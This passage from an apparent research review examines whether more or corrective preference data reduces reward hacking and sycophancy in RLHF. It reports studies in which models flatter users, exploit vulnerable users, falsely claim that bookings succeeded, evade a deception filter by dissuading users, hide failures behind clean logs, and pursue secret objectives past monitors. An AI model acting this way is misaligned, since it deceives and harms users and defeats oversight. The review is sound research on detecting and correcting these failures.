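Chandna and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the missing text fully explains the reward hacking they reproduced. In their run without the story, reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the new model or the new prompts must have removed that pattern. They also count a result as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, but a policy whose accuracy stays at chance could still become more persuasive, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported. Only human evaluators could settle whether that happened here, and the replication did not include any.

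The critique applies less strongly to the programming result. Training cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, and said they would be surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in production systems trained on user feedback, but they object to treating these numbers as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does.

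### Models trained on another model's approval

Other experiments have produced the same pattern without human evaluators. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small models on math word problems, using a larger model's approval as the reward. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had all the information it needed. It still accepted an answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. That policy's accuracy stayed flat when the judge supplied the reward, but rose by 5.4 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.3 to 9.6) when the reward came from the correct labels. A smaller policy showed no detectable gain under either reward, so its failure to improve cannot be attributed to the judge.

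A more capable judge may help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found severe reward hacking in policies trained on judges that do not reason before scoring. Policies trained on judges that do reason improved according to gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model that had provided the preference labels for training the judges. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had learned an effective strategy. Because the stronger judge is also a model, and the smaller judges were trained on its labels, its scores cannot show whether the policies learned to write better answers or answers that both judges overrate.

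*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured what kind of language earns approval. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80 percent of a model's answers, a 48 percent increase. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). In a similar setting, *RLHS* (2025) had people rate a shopping assistant again after considering how their purchase had turned out.

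### Flattering answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim. It is a useful test case because evaluators may reward it for two reasons. They may lack a fact and so share the user's mistake, or they may know better and still prefer the more agreeable answer. Telling them the facts would not help in the second case.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. To see whether evaluators had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful. They fitted a statistical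 model to predict the evaluators' choices from these features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the chance that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The evaluators also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing answers against the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. When they gave the same reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for the truth, selecting answers by its scores produced more truthful ones. The model's scores could therefore separate some true answers from flattering ones, but did not always rank the true ones first. In another test, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues point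 out that the human part of that test used answers from a model instructed to deceive, so it is better evidence of what can fool people than of what ordinary training produces.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated this case from agreeing with a user who is wrong. A model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92 percent of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often evaluators preferred the answer that agreed more with the user minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

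| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is justified. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues studied, it nearly disappears when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, it is strongest in those cases. In Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries to study differences in values, the preference leans slightly against agreement. The preference seems to depend heavily on who the evaluators are and what they are asked to judge.

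These results count against the strongest version of the claim that data cannot help. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because comparisons fail to capture most of what evaluators care about but do capture agreement, which is an easy sign of quality. If that were true of every kind of comparison, Community Alignment should also favor agreement with invalid claims. The narrower claim that more votes from Chatbot Arena would preserve its voters' existing preference is easier to defend. Even accurate labels carry some risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if most users in a dataset are right, a model may learn that agreement itself earns reward, and then agree with users who are wrong.

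### How training amplifies a small preference

A weak preference in the labels can still have a large effect on behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Like the theorems on partial observability, their analysis assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimization. Using the same $\beta$ as in the formula for DPO, where a smaller value lets the policy move further from the starting model, training with reward $r$ leads to the policy

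$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Now take a prompt that contains a false claim. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the claim. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones. After training, the share that agrees is

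$$p' = \frac{p\, m_1}{p\, m_1 + (1 - p)\, m_0}$$

Sycophancy increases whenever $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. Suppose that 30 percent of the starting model's answers agree with the claim, and that evaluators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55 percent of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for an agreeing answer is then higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. The share of agreeing answers rises to 34 percent with $\beta = 1$ and to 76 percent with $\beta = 0.1$. More labels from the same evaluators would not change these shares.

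The average reward can also mislead developers about whether training will make agreeing answers more or less common. Suppose that every correcting answer scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −1, and the remaining one in ten is charming enough to score 3. Agreeing answers score worse on average, and gentle training with $\beta = 10$ reduces their share slightly, from 30 to 29 percent. With $\beta = 1$, the charming answers become much more common and raise the share to 50 percent. A developer who checked for sycophancy early in training could miss this increase.

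Shapira and colleagues then looked for such rewards in practice. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken opinion, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers next had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased where it favored correction, as the theory predicts.

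They suggest that the evaluators' preference may come from sympathy for the user and from agreement with the user's mistake. If agreement matters, sycophancy should be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, since that person holds the mistaken belief. This is still a conjecture. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a false claim. In theory, this stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the policy as little as possible. But someone has to know that the claim is false to apply the penalty, and evaluators who share the user's mistake don't know this.

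### How large the effect is in production models

The experiments show that preference training can make models more convincing without making them more correct, and that it can amplify a preference for agreement. They are much weaker evidence of how large either effect is in current production models. Wen and colleagues found that false positives rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, but they used 7-billion-parameter models, and their reward model for the reading task had no access to the story. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an automated judge. Instructions to the judge that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate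 agreement and others reduced it.

Measurements on deployed models rarely isolate the effect of training. Sharma and colleagues showed that assistants in 2023 were sycophantic, but they could not compare each assistant with a copy without preference training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. That increase comes from what the model reads during use, and it would add to anything the model had learned from the labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that sycophancy can reach the public, but a single episode is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

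To measure the effect directly, a developer would need to save a copy of a production model before preference training. Evaluators with limited time would then judge the saved copy and the finished model on the same problems, with answers that experts had checked without a time limit. None of these studies did this with a current production model.

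## Adding more labels from evaluators with the same view

The easiest way to get more data is to ask the same kind of evaluators for more labels. This fixes some faults in a reward model, and several research groups have measured how much it helps.

### What a larger dataset improves

Random labeling errors do little harm. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the winner and loser in 30 percent of the labels in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models from four different starting models on each dataset. In 13 of the 16 cases, the reward model kept more than 90 percent of its best accuracy. If 90 percent of labels favor one response, random swaps at this rate lower that share to 66 percent, so the majority still favors the same response.

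More labels from the same evaluators would not remove systematic errors, which are also harder to detect. Developers who tested the reward model on new labels from these evaluators would miss the errors, because the new labels would contain them too.

A larger dataset also covers cases that a small one barely includes. In *WorldPM*, Alibaba's Qwen team (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. The models learned to predict which answer in a pair had more net votes. Longer answers usually won, and early in training a model correctly classified 82 percent of the pairs in which the longer answer won but only 57 percent of those in which the shorter one did. With more data, accuracy kept rising on the pairs won by shorter answers and held steady on the rest. The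 model had first learned to favor longer answers, and more data corrected this because it included enough pairs in which voters had recognized that the shorter answer was better.

Theory gives a similar picture of how reward models generalize to new answers. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proved that if a reward model's uncertainty vanishes as the dataset grows, its scores converge to those of an idealized human. The paper also got more from each label by having evaluators compare answers that shared an opening and then branched. Models trained on these comparisons beat the baselines 65 percent of the time on average. But the proof assumes that each label equals the true difference in value plus random noise, so it doesn't cover the errors evaluators make because they lack a fact.

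### How optimization outruns the reward model

A reward model trained on a finite number of labels has errors, and a policy trained against it will learn to exploit them. The reward model's score then keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this effect.

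Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues needed, so they replaced the evaluators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its score the "gold" reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and measured how the gold reward changed.

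They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far a policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold reward follows one of two curves, depending on the method of optimization:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

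Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. RL is reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ would therefore double both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

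More labels raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Beyond that, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Training once on four times as many labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels gave no benefit. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of labels.

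The timing of label collection also matters. Suppose developers divide reinforcement learning into $k$ stages of equal distance, and before each stage they collect labels on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is higher by $\beta d \ln k$ than it would be with a single stage. This fits Christiano and colleagues' finding that feedback throughout training stopped their policies from exploiting situations that nobody had labeled.

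### A scaling law for the number of labels

Four years later, a group at MIT proposed the missing formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They argue that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

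$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Their explanation treats the gold rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and gives no information about any others, so the best a policy can do with these labels is pick the best answer they cover. The best of $2M$ normal draws exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2 \ln 2M}$ standard deviations, which grows very slowly with $M$. If $K$, the limit on how far the policy may move, is smaller than $\ln M$, it restricts the policy and extra labels add little. If $K$ is larger, the labels are the limit, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

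In the experiments, the best gold reward that each proxy could reach followed this curve closely as the dataset grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The fit was only slightly looser when simulated random error changed 33.6 percent of the labels. If the curve continues, repeating the improvement over that range would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. With the plain logarithm of $M$, which fits nearly as well in several of the tests, it would take 150 million. On either curve, adding labels of the same kind brings quickly diminishing returns.

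### Gold is only the label source

In both experiments, the gold model is the source of the labels as well as the standard of quality, so the labels are right by definition, apart from any random error the researchers add. With real evaluators, the reward model's error about an episode has two parts. Ignoring a constant, as before,

$$\hat{G}(a) - G(a) = \big[\hat{G}(a) - G_{\text{obs}}(a)\big] + \big[G_{\text{obs}}(a) - G(a)\big]$$

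The first bracket is the distance from the reward model to the evaluators' judgments, and the second is the distance from those judgments to the truth. The scaling laws describe how the first bracket shrinks with more labels, but the second doesn't depend on the number of labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the second distance, and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

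A developer can't use a healthy scaling curve to rule out that the policy is exploiting the evaluator. If the evaluator who trusted clean logs had supplied the gold reward, the curve would have shown steady progress while the agent learned to hide its failures. With enough labels, the proxy would match the gold reward and overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' sense would disappear, but the exploitation could remain.

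### What happened when researchers scaled real preference data

Some studies have trained reward models on labels from people and tested them on questions with known answers, which can show whether more labels bring a reward model closer to the truth. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on their 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and tested them on three kinds of judgment.

| Judgment | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
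|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and answers that are off-topic or incomplete | Improves with data | Improves | Improves |
| Choosing the correct answer in code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following | No improvement | Improves weakly on two tests, worsens on some harder ones | Improves on all six tests |
| Matching the overall preferences of people or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

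The first row supports the view that alignment is partly a data problem. Reward models often give high scores to polished answers that contain errors, and Wang and colleagues suggest that too little training data may be the cause. In the second row, the labels evidently contained information about correctness, but only the largest model could learn to use it across all the tests.

The third row is harder to interpret. With more data, the reward models relied less on length and formatting, but some of the people and models whose preferences served as the test seem to like long, heavily formatted answers. A reward model can therefore agree less with these evaluators without becoming worse. Correcting for style made the 72-billion-parameter model look better than the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but it did not reveal any improvement with more data. Wang and colleagues leave the reason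 open.

The source of the labels made a large difference even with the same number of labels. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a reward model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. The sites differ in their topics and answers as well as their voters, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of what the voters knew.

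In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI, a company that trains open reward models, tested more directly what evaluators need. They assembled 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and trained their main models on the 26 million that passed their checks. In an earlier version of the dataset, they added 12 million unchecked pairs, and the resulting reward model was no better than the one they started with. Adding checked pairs steadily improved the model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8 percent of that version, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

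They then varied what the people checking the labels had to work with. The starting model averaged 71.0 points across the benchmarks.

- Evaluators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points.
- Evaluators who also received a description of the task and guidelines for judging it added 1.1 points.
- Evaluators who followed the full protocol added 3.2 points. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code.

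The same evaluators worked on comparable sets of pairs under all three conditions. Before this work, reward models trained on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is unlikely to be. Most of the benefit of "curation" in this experiment therefore came from tools that let evaluators find information they could not see in the answers.

Adding more prompts can fail for a similar reason. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added 5 million new training prompts to an original 1 million and saw no improvement. The new prompts were for the policy to answer and came with no new preference labels, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding more labels. On about 90 percent of the new prompts, the reward model scored the policy's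 answer above a reference answer that was supposed to be at least as good. When the researchers read the policy's answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and that the highest-scoring ones showed the most severe reward hacking.

To remedy this, the ByteDance team kept only the 10 percent of new prompts with the lowest scores and began training with mathematics and code. The resulting models beat those trained on the original prompts alone. Automatic checks, such as running a program, resisted reward hacking best, followed by a reward model that compared each answer with a known correct one. A reward model that had only a reference chosen by another reward model did worst.

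### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These studies found that extra data of the same kind can be useless. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, suggests that it can also do harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, fully released on April 25, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

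The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI already combined several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings likely amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

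An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while user ratings score it two points above. If user ratings have weight $w$ in the total and the primary signal has weight $1 - w$, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$2w - (1 - w) = 3w - 1$$

Training favors flattery once $w$ exceeds one-third. Collecting more ratings would make the estimate of users' two-point preference more precise but would not change this threshold. Training can favor flattery even if the added data isn't mostly wrong. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

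OpenAI's checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of judgment. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The company's standard tests of behavior also looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

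The episode is weaker evidence about added data than it first appears, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no results from retraining the model without the user ratings. People may also enjoy flattery even when they recognize it, so the fault need not have come from missing information. Some of it probably did, since a person who rates an answer immediately can't know how the advice will turn out. OpenAI said in a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

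The company planned to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight in training and to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good, and would give more weight to its expert testers' impressions. Its remedies did not include collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

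### Whether many evaluators can make up for what each one misses

The best argument for more labels is that evaluators don't all have the same view. One checks the arithmetic, another knows the law, and a third recognizes an invented citation. A large enough group might notice most of what each member misses. Measured disagreement among evaluators is consistent with this. In earlier studies that Shen, Sharma and Qin cite, evaluators agreed with one another or with the recorded preference only about three-quarters of the time.

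Pooling works well when evaluators' mistakes are independent. Suppose evaluator $i$ misjudges an answer by $b + e_i$, where $b$ is an error that everyone shares and $e_i$ is the evaluator's own error, which averages zero across the group. The average judgment of a large group is then off by $b$, because the individual errors cancel. They cancel even if each evaluator makes the same error every time, so labels from many people may remove a bias that more labels from one person could never remove.

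Opposite biases can also offset each other, though not always fully. For example, an equal mix of the Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied would still favor agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims by about 11 percentage points, if the two sets were otherwise alike.

The way developers combine labels matters as well. Consider a well-written answer with a flaw, compared with a plainer answer that is correct. Evaluators who miss the flaw prefer the flawed answer 70 percent of the time, and those who notice it do so 10 percent of the time. If a share $s$ of evaluators notice the flaw, the flawed answer wins in a share of comparisons equal to

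$$0.7(1 - s) + 0.1s = 0.7 - 0.6s$$

The pooled labels favor the correct answer only if more than a third of evaluators notice the flaw. If one in five notices it, the flawed answer wins 58 percent of comparisons, no matter how many evaluators label them. Standard RLHF then treats the informed minority's labels as noise around the majority's view.

The same evaluators could do much better by sharing what they find. If each of ten evaluators has an independent one-in-five chance of noticing the flaw, at least one will notice it 89 percent of the time. If that person can show the others, the whole group can judge correctly. But a preference label records only which answer the person chose, not why. Similarly, a few GPT-4o testers sensed a problem, but users' approval outweighed their impressions.

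Few experiments have tested pooling itself. Stack Exchange's net votes combine the judgments of many users, which may help explain why they make good training data, but these users often know the subject and can try out an answer before voting. Pooling verdicts from language models was less successful. When Liu and colleagues combined several models' verdicts without human guidance, their reward model improved by only 0.1 points, which they say may be due to chance. Models trained on similar text may share many blind spots, or these models may have been too weak to judge well.

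Training also makes shared blind spots more important. If enough evaluators notice a kind of mistake, the reward model penalizes it and the policy learns to avoid it. The remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that most of the group misses, so a group that looked diverse on the starting model's answers may make much more similar errors on the trained model's. If the agent discards an error before anyone reads the log, $s$ is zero, and adding more people who read that log does not help unless one of them has also seen the machine.

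## Adding datasets meant to correct the behavior

Developers who discover that evaluators reward a fault can keep the feedback, which may be useful in other ways, and mix in a second dataset to train the model to be honest, safe or accurate. Whether this works depends on how much weight the added data get, which situations they cover, and whether the model can tell those situations from the ones in which the fault is still rewarded.

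### How corrective data push back

Return to the agent whose hidden failures leave clean logs. Evaluators who read only the log prefer a hidden failure to a reported error in 85 percent of comparisons. Suppose a developer adds comparisons of the same two kinds of episode, and these favor the reported error 95 percent of the time. If they make up a share $w$ of the labels, the hidden failure wins in a share equal to

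$$0.85(1 - w) + 0.05w = 0.85 - 0.8w$$

Training stops favoring concealment once $w$, the share of corrective labels, exceeds about 44 percent. At 25 percent, the hidden failure still wins 65 percent of comparisons.

Building that dataset requires knowing which clean logs hide failures. It is easier to get general honesty data, which might, for example, reward a model for admitting that it named the wrong capital city. Suppose the model has answered a factual question wrongly, and let $u$ be its score for concealing the error minus its score for admitting it. For a failed computer task, let the same difference be $u + v$, so $v$ measures how differently the model treats computer tasks. Labels that favor admission 95 percent of the time push $u$ toward −2.9, while the evaluators' labels push $u + v$ toward 1.7.

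A model that can tell the two situations apart can fit both datasets by setting $v$ to 4.6. It then admits its mistakes about capitals but still hides failed installations, and more honesty data about capitals would not change this. If the model can't tell the situations apart, $v$ is zero and its behavior depends on the relative weights of the two datasets, as in the first calculation. Real training usually falls between these cases. It stops before the model fits every label, so honesty learned in one situation can spread to another, and only experiments can show how far.

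### Safety data against flawed ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate each answer from 1 to 10. In every round, they trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. They built four environments in which a bad answer could earn a good rating.

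| Environment | Why a bad answer earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistant | Users could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who took the risk had a good experience at first | To leave out the dangers |
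| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Like the evaluators who read only the log, the booking users lacked a fact. The therapy users mostly wanted the wrong thing, so the therapy environment tests whether corrective data helps with flawed feedback in general rather than with missing information.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four environments. In the therapy environment, the researchers then gave most users better judgment. Even when only 2 percent remained vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while advising everyone else appropriately. A developer who tested the model on randomly chosen users would find this harmful encouragement in at most about 2 percent of conversations.

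The model needed very little information to tell vulnerable users from others. At first, a profile described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the vulnerable users even faster. When nothing at the start of the conversation distinguished them, the model used the conversation itself, and ended up behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with others.

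Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding examples from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, to every round of training. The added examples had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. A model that can identify vulnerable users can learn to behave safely in general and still learn to exploit those users. HH-RLHF is also imperfect for this purpose because its evaluators slightly favored answers that agreed with the user.

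The safety data did improve the model's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. But these benchmarks had barely detected the effects of the harmful training, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the remedy worked.

### Filtering out bad examples

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that added vetoed answers to the examples the model was trained to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

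In the booking environment, the filter had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception. The filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This let it avoid reporting the error and was harder to recognize as deception. The same thing happened with all four versions of the filter.

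In the booking and risky-choice environments, the filter missed many subtle attempts to steer users. In the therapy and political environments, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed. Giving the filter access to the facts was therefore not enough, because it also had to detect each new form of the behavior.

These environments were artificial. The booking tool always failed, and the simulated users in the risky-choice environment were unrealistically pleased with the results of bad decisions. The safety datasets were general, and Williams and colleagues did not try a large set of good answers to these particular vulnerable users, so their results are stronger evidence against broad safety data than against targeted data. The fourth filter came closest to targeted data because it used the model's own bad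 answers as counterexamples, but it could include only the ones GPT-4o-mini recognized as bad.

### Safety training that comes first

Safety data may work better if the model learns from them before it is trained on the flawed reward. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the environments and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were vulnerable. For each prompt, a model wrote five answers, and training reinforced the better-rated ones. A model could therefore learn to exploit users only if it sometimes did so already. The earlier experiment had picked the extremes from about 160 conversations at a time, which gave rare harmful answers a better chance of being reinforced.

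A rough calculation shows how prior safety training could help. Each run produced 3,000 answers, about 1,500 of them to vulnerable users. If the starting model gives such users a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that rate stays constant, a run has a 78 percent chance of containing at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance falls to 14 percent. But even at that rate, a run 100 times as long would almost certainly contain several, so this protection weakens as training continues.

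Safety training reduced exploitation in the therapy environment. Two base models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size as the base models did so little or not at all. Larger chat models also exploited users less in this environment (correlation −0.84), but they exploited users more in the environments for advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

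To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice environment step by step. They told the model that it was a therapist and that some users were vulnerable, and they removed the differences in writing style between the two groups. The correlation then came close to the one in the therapy environment. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit signs that care is needed, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle signs, such as a user writing as if seeking approval. Safety training may protect users in situations that resemble its examples but leave a capable model free to exploit users elsewhere.

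The models' behavior before training gave little indication of how they would behave afterward. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, began with no measured tendency to exploit vulnerable users. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model was worse than the two smaller models in its family.

Broader safety data may cover more of these situations. Eshuijs and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, which found that reward hacking in production training environments led to misalignment on other tasks, including realistic work by AI agents. Diversified safety training was one of several remedies that worked. Another was inoculation prompting, in which the model is instructed to show the unwanted behavior during training so that it shows less of it later.

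*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) also found that the safety behavior models learned carried over to new tasks and scenarios. It used tasks that a model could complete within the rules, though it could gain by breaking them. Violations learned under the task reward also carried over, and they could become frequent even when such tasks made up a minority of the training data.

### Training models to report their own faults

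Another kind of dataset teaches the model to admit the fault without correcting it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples built from 385 school-level questions, which GPT-4.1 also generated. Each question appears twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly.

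They then gave the model much longer tasks, with instructions to pursue an objective and keep it secret. In one task, it had to plan a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective. The untrained model always denied it. The trained model's answers identified hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task.

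The effect spread much further than the capital-city example would suggest, since admitting a wrong quiz answer has little in common with revealing a plot after as many as 150 turns of work. The training let people find out more by asking, but the model still pursued its hidden objectives and evaded an automated monitor about as often as before.

In another test, Li and colleagues chose difficult questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to correctly call those answers false, most of the benefit for hidden objectives disappeared. Much of it returned when they trained the model to call the answers true, as it apparently believed. The examples seem to teach a model to report its own beliefs, so an agent that mistakenly thinks its program works could honestly report that it does.

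Another reason for caution is that the objectives came from written instructions, and a model might be unable to describe one it had picked up in training. Fine-tuning also weakened GPT-4.1's adherence to its developer's instructions. When they conflicted with a user's, it followed the developer's in 72 percent of cases before fine-tuning and 61 percent after. Li and colleagues think this drop contributed to the confessions but was probably not their main cause.

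The experiment also had no evaluators who punished admissions. In the clean-log example, evaluators rate a reported error below a hidden one, so further training on their ratings would work against any habit of confessing. A developer would have to keep the admissions from affecting that reward, or let evaluators read them before judging the episode.

### Correcting failures that researchers can measure

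The strongest evidence for corrective training comes from failures that researchers already know how to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to correct ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method and data, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions.

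Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For a benchmark with a perfect score of 1, progress was the share of the gap that training closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

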